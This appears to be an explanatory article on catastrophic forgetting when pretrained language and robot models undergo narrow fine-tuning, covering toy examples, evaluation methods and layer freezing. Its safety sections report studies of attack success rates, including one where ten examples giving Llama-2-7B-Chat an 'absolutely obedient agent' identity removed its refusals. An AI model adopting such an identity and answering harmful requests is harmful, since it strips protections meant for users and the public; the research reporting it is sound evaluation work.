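# Keeping a Pretrained Model's Broad Abilities Through Narrow Fine-Tuning

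## How training on a narrow task damages what a model already knew

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large and general body of data. It is popular because it is cheap. A hospital that wants summaries of discharge notes, or a laboratory that wants a robot to fold towels, can start from a network that already handles language or images and train it on a modest set of examples of the new job. The common side effect is that this training makes the network worse at things it could do before and that the new examples did not cover. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. In language models, the damage can extend to reasoning, robustness and safety behaviour (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Forgetting in Language Models*).

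Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They taught a small network 17 sums involving the number one, then 17 involving the number two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, and to zero by the fifteenth.

### Weights, losses and gradients

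A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It processes an input layer by layer, and the values each layer produces, called activations, are the network's representation of that input. The last layer of a language model turns the final representation into a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next.

Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient on another batch of examples. The learning rate sets the size of the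 step.

Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous general corpus. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and in doing so learns grammar, facts and some reasoning. Instruction tuning comes next, on requests paired with good answers, so that the model responds to a question instead of continuing the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists training on preferences between answers as the stage after that. A chat model that a developer downloads has usually been through all three stages.

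Narrow fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on data from one task or domain. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The backbone is the pretrained network that a developer adapts, not including any new modules attached to it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Its backbone is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text.

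### A model with two weights

A model small enough to work through by hand can show how forgetting happens. It takes two numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results: output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose pretraining set both weights to 1. On the old input, (1, 1), the model correctly outputs 2. The new task has a single input, (1, 0), with target 3. The model outputs 1, which is 2 too low.

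The loss is half the squared error, so its gradient is the error times the input, here −2 × (1, 0) = (−2, 0). Gradient descent therefore raises the first weight and doesn't change the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (1.2, 1). This raises the new output from 1 to 1.2, but it also raises the old output from 2 to 2.2, because the old input uses the same first weight. The loss doesn't include the old input, so training doesn't correct this change. It ends with weights of (3, 1), a new output of 3 and an old output of 4.

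Three protections give three different endings.

| Training on the new example | Final weights | New output (target 3) | Old output (correct value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Unprotected | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| First weight frozen | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Squared penalty of strength 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Together with the old example | (3, −1) | 3 | 2 |

Freezing the first weight keeps the old output exactly the same but also prevents all learning. The second weight is not frozen, but its gradient is zero because the second number of the new input is zero.

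The penalty adds half the squared distance between the current weights and the original ones to the loss. The task loss pulls the first weight towards 3 and the penalty pulls it back towards 1, so it settles at 2 and both outputs are wrong by 1. With a penalty of strength λ, the new output is wrong by 2λ/(1+λ) and the old one by 2/(1+λ), so changing λ shifts error between the outputs but the total is always 2.

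Training on both examples gives (3, −1), which fits both exactly, so a setting that lost nothing did exist. Neither the freeze nor the penalty could reach it, because that requires lowering the second weight, and only the old example supplies a gradient in that direction. Alternating between the examples, fitting each one fully in turn, also converges to (3, −1). The error on the old input after each fit to the new one is 2, then 1, then 0.5, halving each time towards zero.

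How far the old output moves depends on how much the two inputs overlap. In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input, so the overlap is the dot product of the inputs, here 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. If the new input had been (1, −1), the dot product would have been zero, and unprotected training would have ended at weights (2.5, −0.5), with the new output at 3 and the old output still at 2.

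Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analyzed the general linear case in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, assuming that one set of weights solves every task. When a model trains on two tasks once each, it is certain to forget nothing only if the tasks' input directions are the same or perpendicular. The worst-case forgetting is proportional to cos²θ(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between the two directions. It peaks at 45 degrees, the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0). Identical directions are safe only because of the assumption that one set of weights solves both tasks. Tasks with the same inputs must then have the same answers, so training on the second doesn't overwrite what the model learned from the first.

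### Interference in real networks

In a network with billions of weights the same reasoning holds for a small enough step. Let η be the learning rate, and let g_old and g_new be the gradients of the loss on old and new data. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, derive the change in the old loss after one step on the new data:

change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

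Training on the new data lowers the old task's loss when the gradients for the old and new tasks point in broadly the same direction, giving a positive dot product, and raises it when they point in opposing directions. Interference is hard to eliminate by design because, as French observed, the shared weights behind catastrophic forgetting also let a network generalise from one case to another.

In the two-weight model, the old loss and its gradient both start at exactly zero, so the formula predicts no change at the first step. But the old output changes immediately, and the loss grows from then on. It is therefore often clearer to track outputs than losses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) does this for classifiers. It shows that when a model takes a step on a training example, the change in the log-probabilities for another, observed input is a product of three factors: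 the gap between prediction and target on the training example, the overlap between the gradients of the outputs on the two inputs, and a rescaling that depends on the current prediction for the observed input. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, one step on an image of a "4" also raised the probability of "4" for an image of a "9", and hardly affected the output for a "0".

Yang and colleagues tested the loss version on five Qwen and Llama language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on the benchmark questions it had answered incorrectly, then counted how many of the others it forgot. Among the mastered questions whose gradients opposed those of the new data, they compared the most strongly opposed third with the most weakly opposed third. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the strongly opposed questions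 and 0.9% of the weakly opposed ones. Most other combinations of model and benchmark show a similar contrast. The 3-billion-parameter Llama on medical questions is an exception, with rates of 12.6% and 11.1%, so opposition between gradients does not explain all forgetting.

An experiment that deliberately varied the overlap provides more direct evidence. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 factual questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. The decline did not occur when they left those facts out, so the damage here came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

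They then taught the model invented places and the countries these lie in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", some had random identifiers, and two other kinds of name were in between. With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on real locations by up to 39 points, and the random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4, with the other two kinds in between. At 10,000 facts, the losses for the four kinds were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, and they rose with the similarity between the invented names and real cities in the model's representations before any fine-tuning. If the cause were only a shortage of storage, the losses should have been about equal for every kind of name. Limited capacity is still a second cause of forgetting in small or heavily trained models.

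A model's gradients at the start of fine-tuning are not enough to list the facts it will lose. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried something close to this on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They changed the weights slightly in chosen directions and predicted how the margin of each protected fact, its lead over the best wrong answer, would respond. Predictions and measurements correlated at 0.974 or better, but five forecasts of forgetting that they had registered in advance failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any at which they had checked the predictions. They could bound the risk only for facts whose sensitivity to the weights changed little during the run, compared with the fact's distance from being forgotten. Gradient overlap seems to describe the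 effect of a single step well, but it is a poor way to predict the result of thousands of steps.

A failed test shows that a model's outputs have changed, but not necessarily that its old knowledge is gone. French reports early experiments in which networks that failed every test of their old associations relearned them very quickly, which suggests that some trace had survived, although later work found that some forgetting goes deeper. Kaplan and colleagues likewise allow that some of their model's errors may reflect damaged recall of facts still in the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the old knowledge as destroyed and the loss as irreversible without retraining, which is too strong as a general rule.

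### Four choices

Anyone who fine-tunes a model has to settle four things, whether deliberately or by accepting the defaults of a software library.

One is which weights are allowed to change. In the two-weight model, freezing the first weight stops all change and freezing the second makes no difference, so which weights are frozen matters more than how many. Yang and colleagues split the dot product above into one term per weight and found that changes to 50% to 75% of the weights typically raised the old loss. When they froze those weights and trained the rest, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned 189 new MMLU questions and forgot none of those it had mastered. With ordinary fine-tuning, it learned 127 and forgot 193. But the method needs the old questions to compute the sign of each weight's term. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters,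 forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings (the weights that score each candidate token) of tokens that rarely occur in the new data. Damping the optimiser's steps in the output layer alone removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations.

A developer can also control which gradients reach the trainable weights. Freezing a weight prevents all updates to it. A stop-gradient is more selective, since it passes values forward unchanged but blocks gradients on the way back. A developer can place one between a language backbone and a new module that outputs robot movements, so that the movement loss trains only the module while a text loss continues to train the backbone. This is particularly important when the module starts from random weights and its early gradients carry little useful information.

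Then there is what the loss penalises. The penalty in the toy example acted on the weights, and it resisted useful and harmful movement alike. A penalty on changes to the old *output* would have left the model free to reach (3, −1), since the old output there is still 2. For language models the usual measure of such a change is the KL divergence. If the reference model, a fixed copy from before fine-tuning, gives token i the probability p(i), and the fine-tuned model gives it q(i), then

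KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log [p(i)/q(i)]

with the sum running over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the fine-tuned one moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms). Marek and colleagues show the effect on a small network that learns one stretch of a curve and then another: with a KL penalty on the old stretch, the earlier predictions stay in place while the network fits the new points.

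The last choice is which data to use. Marek and colleagues trained a language model of 2 million parameters on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after another, and its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed when training on the next began. Mixing in examples of the earlier tasks prevented the collapse, even though the model itself had generated them. The choice of data also affects the choice of penalty, because a penalty on outputs is computed on a particular set of inputs and protects behaviour only as far as those inputs represent it.

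## Measuring what must survive before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning software reports the loss on the new task at every step, but the developer has to test older abilities separately. Before any training, the developer should list the abilities the finished model will still need, choose a test for each, and run every test on the original model to get a baseline. The tests after fine-tuning should use the same prompts and scoring rules. A customer-service model, for example, might need to follow formatting instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but getting worse at chemistry would probably not matter.

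The next step is to save copies of the model during training (checkpoints) and repeat the tests on several of them. A single test at the end can mislead, because a model can gain and lose correct answers during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models answered up to 25% of benchmark questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end.

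Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, looked for a simpler way to detect forgetting than running a full set of tests. Neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the others. However, three of their nine tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts) led to the same choice of training settings as all nine.

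### Comparing methods at equal performance

A method that only slows learning will seem to protect old abilities, because a model that never trains forgets nothing. In the two-weight model, training with the penalty settled at weights (2, 1). Training without the penalty, in small steps, passes through the same weights, so stopping it early would have given the same result. Only a comparison at equal performance on the new task can show whether a method protects old abilities or just slows learning.

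To compare fine-tuning methods, we can plot learning against forgetting, with the average score on the old tests on the horizontal axis and the new-task score on the vertical axis. We train with each method at several learning rates, vary any other setting that controls how far it moves the model, and plot every checkpoint. A method's frontier consists of the points that no other point from the same method beats on both axes. At the new-task score the application needs, the method whose frontier is further to the right has the higher average score on the old tests.

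Joshi and colleagues show how misleading it can be to test only one combination of learning rate and batch size. They fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools in two separate runs, one with a learning rate five times higher and batches four times larger than the other.

| Model (scores in %) | Tool use | IFEval | Code | MMLU | Average of six old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
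| Original | 41.2 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
| Gentle settings | 66.3 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 71.6 | 63.5 |
| Aggressive settings | 67.4 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 70.5 | 54.3 |

The tool-use test has 97 questions, so the aggressive run's advantage is only one question. A developer who looked only at the first column would choose that run and lose 30 points on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions.

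The same problem affects published comparisons. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reproduced its result when they trained each method only at its best learning rate for the new task. When they varied the learning rate on the small GPT-2 model, they found, for every LoRA checkpoint, a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned at least as much and forgot less.

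Joshi and colleagues propose two ways to pick a checkpoint to deploy. One is to maximise the sum of the changes in new-task and old-task scores. The other is to take the largest new-task gain that keeps forgetting within a fixed limit, such as 2 points. The second seems safer if the limit applies to each essential ability separately. In their runs on bar-exam questions, the checkpoint with the best sum had lost an average of 9.9 points across the old tests, but 19 on mathematics and 23 on IFEval.

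### What the common tests cover

IFEval is probably the most useful single test for a language model. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 541 prompts, which contain 25 types of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. The strict score checks the answer as written. The loose score also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes formatting marks or the first or last line. This keeps a harmless "Sure, here it is" from causing a failure, but it can also let an answer that breaks a word limit pass. Either score can count whole prompts or single instructions. The same GPT-4 answers scored 76.9% when counted strictly by prompt and 85.4% when counted loosely by instruction, so a before-and-after comparison has to use the same variant both times.

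IFEval checks an answer's form but not its content, so four hundred words of nonsense can meet a word-count requirement. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, partly addresses this by giving zero to any answer that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language. A high score may also not carry over to new constraints, because *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models overfit to a small set of checkable ones.

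General-knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU are mostly multiple-choice, which makes them poor at detecting lost abilities. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that required free text, but by only 3 to 8 on tests with fixed answer options. Average accuracy can also hide losses when gains offset them. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts questions that flip from right to wrong separately from those that flip from wrong to right, and subtracts the flips expected from lucky guesses. With k options and accuracy a before fine-tuning and b after, the expected share of right-to-wrong flips due to guessing is (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b). For four options and a fall from 80% to 70%, that is 2% of the questions.

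A developer can also run the original and fine-tuned models on the same inputs and measure the distance between their activations at each layer. This shows where in the network the processing changed, and it doesn't require reference answers. But the distance doesn't reliably show how much ability changed. If one layer's activations rotate and the next layer's weights rotate to match, the distance can be large even though the outputs are identical. A small shift near a decision boundary, however, can turn a refusal into an answer. The measurement is therefore more useful for locating the source of a known loss than for detecting one.

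### Differences that mean nothing

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited sample of prompts. If a model passes a share p of n independent prompts, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that passes 85% of IFEval's 541 prompts, this is √(0.85 × 0.15/541) ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5 points, and a 95% interval extends about 3 points either way. If two such models were tested on separate prompt sets of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and a gap below roughly 4.3 points would be compatible with no difference.

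Because the original and fine-tuned models answer the same prompts, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends taking differences question by question, which gives a more precise comparison. If a share b of the n prompts flips from right to wrong and a share c from wrong to right, the standard error of the change is √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n). Suppose the IFEval score falls from 85% to 82%. If 6% of prompts flipped to wrong and 3% to right, the standard error is 1.3 points and the fall is probably real. If 12% flipped to wrong and 9% to right, the standard error is 2.0 points and the fall could easily be chance.

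These formulas leave out the variation between training runs. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the tool-use score at the selected settings had a standard deviation of 2.6 points over three runs. Testing many abilities also makes a false alarm more likely. With nine independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. A useful check from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) is to first compare two samples of answers from the same model, since any difference between them is noise.

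### How a broken model can look safe

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A model that refuses everything scores zero, the best possible result, and a model that can no longer write sentences can score zero too. ASR therefore needs to be paired with a measure of over-refusal, which is the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The XSTest benchmark measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts of this kind and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

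Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, studied what happens when researchers measure safety without checking whether the model still works. They fine-tuned each of four chat models (Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen with 4 and 8 billion) with LoRA on five harmless datasets: general instructions (Alpaca), school mathematics (GSM8K), science problems with reasoning, multiple-choice science (ARC) and yes/no reading questions (BoolQ). They used four LoRA configurations and trained for five epochs, or passes through the data. At every epoch they measured task accuracy, where answers were checkable, and collected replies to 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmark sets. They assessed the replies with Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful content. They measured coherence by perplexity, which is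 high when another language model (here GPT-2) assigns the text a low probability.

Fine-tuning on ARC teaches a model to answer with one letter, and the fine-tuned models often answered safety prompts the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these replies unsafe. It did the same when a Llama 8B model fine-tuned on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. The increases in harmful replies measured after ARC fine-tuning are therefore less alarming than they look. In the most accurate Qwen 4B checkpoint, the share of replies that Llama Guard marked harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, while accuracy rose from 78.2% to 86.9%. For Qwen 8B, the harmful share rose from 6.8% to 35.8%.

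A better judge would have called that reply harmless, making the broken model look safe. On BoolQ, Qwen 4B's harmful share fell from 27.0% to 5.2%, but that drop alone can't show whether the model had become more careful or merely terse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score, or recasting the safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task. Harmless prompts would also help, because a one-letter reply to an ordinary question is plainly a failure, but the study used only XSTest's unsafe prompts.

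Results differed between benchmarks even with less restricted output formats. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails. Results also depended on when the models were tested, because harmful replies generally increased in the first two epochs and then declined. Both 8B models finished near their original level on average.

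The study also shows why a safety method needs a matched comparison. SafeLoRA adjusts the LoRA update after training to preserve safety behaviour. On GSM8K with Llama 8B, its safest checkpoint cut harmful replies to 2.5%, compared with 6.9% for ordinary LoRA, but its accuracy was 49.7%, barely above the original model's 45.9% and well below ordinary LoRA's 68.5%. SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint is the fairer comparison. It gave 3.2% harmful replies at 67.8% accuracy, so it was still clearly safer than ordinary LoRA and almost as accurate. With Qwen 8B on the science problems, however, SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint was worse than ordinary LoRA on both measures. These results all come from English-language experiments on small models at one learning rate.

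### How a clumsy robot can look ignorant

A robot can fail because it misunderstood the task or because its arm missed, and it can succeed without using the instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on simulated tasks where it normally succeeds 98.2% of the time. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in plain view, the robot went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and for the named one in 13.0%.

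Researchers therefore report how often a robot attempts the right task separately from how often it completes it. *π0.5* (2025) counts whether the robot selected the correct object. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, automate a similar measure in simulation, with S as the rate of success and D as the rate at which the robot completes some other task available in the scene:

language following rate = S/(S + D)

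The tests cover familiar tasks and four kinds of unfamiliar input: new positions, new examples of known objects, new combinations of known steps, and new categories of object. With one arm, π0.5 succeeded on 62.8% of familiar tasks and 26.4% of those with new categories, and its following rate fell from 87.6% to 44.1%. These figures imply that the robot completed a wrong task in about 9% of familiar episodes and 33% of those with new categories, and completed nothing in about 28% and 40%. Most of the extra failures were therefore completions of the wrong task, and the rest were failures to complete any task. The following rate ignores episodes in which the robot completes nothing, so it means little for a robot that rarely completes a task.

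Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, tried to measure how much general knowledge a VLA can still act on. In their protocol, Act2Answer, two pictures lie on a simulated table and the robot is told to put a cube on one of them, such as the picture of a sheep. The movement is the same for every question. They adapted 1,720 questions in 12 categories from existing VLM benchmarks and ran each with the pictures in both orders, for 3,440 episodes. An answer counts as correct if the cube lands within a set distance of the right picture's centre. In a category with 300 episodes, a score within 5.7 points of 50% is indistinguishable from guessing (1.96 × √(0.25/300) ≈ 0.057).

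The evaluation compared seven VLAs with nine VLMs, which answered in text. The table lists two of the VLAs beside the VLMs they came from, along with a third, Magma, which was trained on a mix of robot data and image-and-text data.

| Category (% correct) | Prismatic (VLM) | OpenVLA, built on it | PaliGemma (VLM) | π0, built on it | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96 | 89 | 47 | 86 | 89 |
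| Telling the time | 96 | 49 | 51 | 48 | 77 |
| Celebrities | 99 | 50 | 48 | 38 | 94 |
| Animals and plants | 82 | 52 | 49 | 45 | 77 |
| Counting | 52 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 |

OpenVLA scored 89% on colour, so its arm can place the cube, and poor control alone doesn't explain why it guesses on clocks and celebrities. Prismatic, its VLM, could answer those questions, so OpenVLA has probably lost usable knowledge. On counting, Prismatic was already guessing and had almost nothing to lose. The π0 figures can't show forgetting either. PaliGemma scored 47% on colour and π0 scored 86%, so the text test evidently understated what PaliGemma could see. Kachaev and colleagues put the typical gap between VLMs and VLAs at 20 to 40 points, but part of it may come from the switch from answering in text to answering by movement.

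The score also depends on aim, because a cube that lands on neither picture counts as wrong. A robot that always knows the answer but misses both pictures half the time scores 50%, the same as a robot with perfect aim that guesses. Enlarging the pictures by 40% cut OpenVLA's colour score from 89% to 71%, although its knowledge of colours can't have changed. Running both layouts showed that SpatialVLA was choosing by position on symmetry, since it scored 90% with the pictures in one order and 0% in the other.

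To look for knowledge that the robot didn't act on, Kachaev and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to predict the correct answer from each layer's activations. In π0, the classifiers' best accuracy averaged 65% in the backbone and 55% in the module that produces movements, against 50% for guessing. The model apparently still held some of that knowledge.

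## Freezing part or all of the pretrained model

If a developer freezes the whole backbone and trains only a new module on top of it, every input produces the same backbone activations as before. Removing the new module and restoring the old output layer brings back the original model's behaviour exactly. If the developer freezes only the lower layers, the activations are guaranteed to stay the same only below the first trainable layer.

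Freezing doesn't control how the new module uses those activations. A robot recording pairs many camera images with a single instruction, and the scene alone is often enough to guess the task. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. A module trained on such data can learn to ignore language even if the backbone still represents it perfectly.

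### Training the output layer first

The simplest option, called linear probing, is to replace the model's output layer, freeze everything below it and train only the new layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on image classification. They argued that full fine-tuning damages good features because the new output layer starts from random or zero weights.

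Their argument uses a linear model. A feature extractor B turns the input x into features Bx, and an output layer v turns the features into a prediction vᵀBx. For a training example with target y, a small step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the extractor in proportion to

(y − vᵀBx) v xᵀ

which is the prediction error times the output layer times the input. The features therefore change only for input directions that occur in the training data. They also change most while the error is large, which is early in training, when the output layer is still poor.

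A small example shows the harm. Suppose a model has one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and outputs v times that feature. The correct function is 2(x₁ + x₂). Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the feature is already correct and only v needs to change, to 2. The new output layer, v, starts at 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 2.

Linear probing raises v to 2, and the model then also gives the correct output of 2 on the unfamiliar input (0, 1). Full fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60, whose product is 2. But b₂ is still 1, so the output on (0, 1) is about 1.25. Stopping early doesn't help, since v is lower at every earlier step. If full fine-tuning starts from v = 2 instead, the error is already zero and the weights don't change.

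Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if the pretrained features are good and the training inputs leave some directions uncovered, the error of full fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs stays above a positive bound throughout training. The bound grows with the mismatch between the initial output layer and the ideal one. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning fits the familiar data better than training only the output layer, which cannot make up for what the frozen features lack.

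This suggests doing linear probing first and full fine-tuning second. Some developers already did this as a rule of thumb, but Kumar and colleagues explained why it might help on unfamiliar data and tested whether it does. Their proof for the two-stage method covers only perfect features, for which linear probing alone would be enough, so the support for the method comes from experiments. They trained on six image datasets and tested on ten sets of unfamiliar images with the same categories.

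| Accuracy (%) | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, average | 82.9 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| Unfamiliar data, average | 66.2 | 59.3 | 68.9 |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photos, clip art and paintings | 79.7 | 55.5 | 80.7 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on a close replica | 82.7 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| Satellite images, familiar regions | 49.1 | 56.5 | 51.8 |

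Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar test sets. The two exceptions were close replicas of the training data. On satellite images from familiar regions, the two-stage recipe scored almost 5 points lower than full fine-tuning, possibly because the pretrained features were poorly suited to that task. In a direct test of feature quality, using an older pretrained model with worse features, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on unfamiliar animal images by 71% to 66%.

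The measured changes in the features fit the theory. On the animal dataset, the two-stage recipe changed the features about a twentieth as much as full fine-tuning. Even the full fine-tuning checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the unfamiliar data reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. However, these tests all concern the new task on unfamiliar inputs. They don't measure whether the model kept its older abilities, although smaller changes in the features make that more likely.

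Later results on linear probing followed by fine-tuning are mixed. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) found that this recipe beat plain fine-tuning on familiar and unfamiliar data for language models too, again with smaller feature changes. But the fine-tuning stage can still reduce performance on unfamiliar data. In three comparisons on image models in *Lipsum-FT* (2024), the recipe scored 1.5 to 4.2 points higher than linear probing alone on familiar data, but lower on the average of four unfamiliar datasets (44.9 versus 45.0, 53.3 versus 54.4, and 64.5 versus 67.4).

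### The two-stage recipe in robots

In a VLA, the new part is usually a network that outputs movements and has hundreds of millions of parameters, so a bad start could do more damage. In *SCAP*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a module of about 900 million parameters on a frozen 9-billion-parameter Qwen VLM. In the second stage, they either kept the VLM frozen or trained it too. Training it raised the success rate from 53.0% to 56.5% on RoboTwin 2.0 and from 53.6% to 58.6% on RoboCasa-GR1, two sets of simulated tasks.

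What the module learns in the first stage seems to matter as much as the freeze. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) hide the instructions during the first stage, so the module learns to control the robot from images alone. They then add language and train everything. The success rate was 84% for picking up unfamiliar objects and 92% with unfamiliar containers, compared with 56% and 66% when they trained everything from the start. When they skipped the first stage and only kept the robot loss from changing the VLM, the rates were 58% and 40%.

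Lin and colleagues found the image-only first stage less dependable. It scored 8.1 points higher than training on complete inputs throughout on RoboTwin 2.0, but only 0.4 points higher on RoboCasa-GR1. They suggest that a module that never receives images and instructions together can lose the connections that combine them, and they built a small mathematical model in which later training can't restore those connections. Their own first stage hides a random 30% of the image and instruction tokens, and it beat the image-only version by 6.3 points on RoboTwin 2.0 and 11.2 on RoboCasa-GR1.

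### Freezing the lower layers

A developer can also freeze the layers nearest the input and train the rest. In language models, this can help when the model still has its old knowledge but no longer uses it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with invented biographies. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

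To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained each checkpoint on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the checkpoint at 150 steps and to 96% for the final one. Almost all the facts had survived, and the new training had mainly disrupted the model's ability to retrieve them when questioned, which the researchers call spurious forgetting. Their analysis of the weights indicated that the first 150 steps largely undid the earlier question-answering training, and that the bottom layers, including the input embeddings, were central to this.

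Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping training once accuracy on the new people passed 99% raised final accuracy on old questions from 11% to 44%. Other methods that didn't use stored old data reached at most 23% at the same accuracy on the new people. Keeping 20% of the old data gave 77%, so freezing prevented only part of the loss. Freezing more layers protected the old answers better at first, but it slowed learning and led to more forgetting late in training.

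Zheng and colleagues then tried the method on four more realistic problems. In the first, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. The other three were a sequence of eight varied tasks, ten rounds of edits to a model's facts, and ten rounds of training on new concepts.

| Frozen layers | ASR after ten examples (%) | Score on eight tasks | Edits recalled (%) | Concepts recalled (%) |
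|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 47.4 | 62.5 | 36.0 |
| Bottom 2, after the first task | not applicable | 48.8 | 70.7 | 42.2 |
| Bottom 3 throughout | 79.6 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 33.7 |
| Bottom 6 throughout | 1.2 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 30.3 |

Freezing three or six layers helped on the eight tasks, which resembled the model's earlier instruction tuning, but hurt when the model had to learn new facts. In those cases, letting every layer adapt to the first task and then freezing only two layers worked better.

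Freezing six layers lowered the ASR from 99.8% to 1.2%, but this figure alone doesn't show whether the model learned the new identity. Zheng and colleagues present the result as evidence of spurious forgetting, not as a defence. Another of their results supports that interpretation. After ordinary fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals, training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals restored refusals for about 99% of test requests.

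In *Beyond Data Scaling*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze part of their robot model, VLAct, during an intermediate training stage. They started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen VLM and trained it on a broad collection of robot data, with image captions mixed in, while freezing the vision encoder, which processes the images, and the lower half of the language layers. They then unfroze everything, attached a new action module and fine-tuned the model on each target task.

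| Layers frozen in the intermediate stage | LIBERO-Plus success (%) | RoboTwin 2.0 success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Vision encoder | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| Vision encoder and lower half of language layers | 82.6 | 80.5 |

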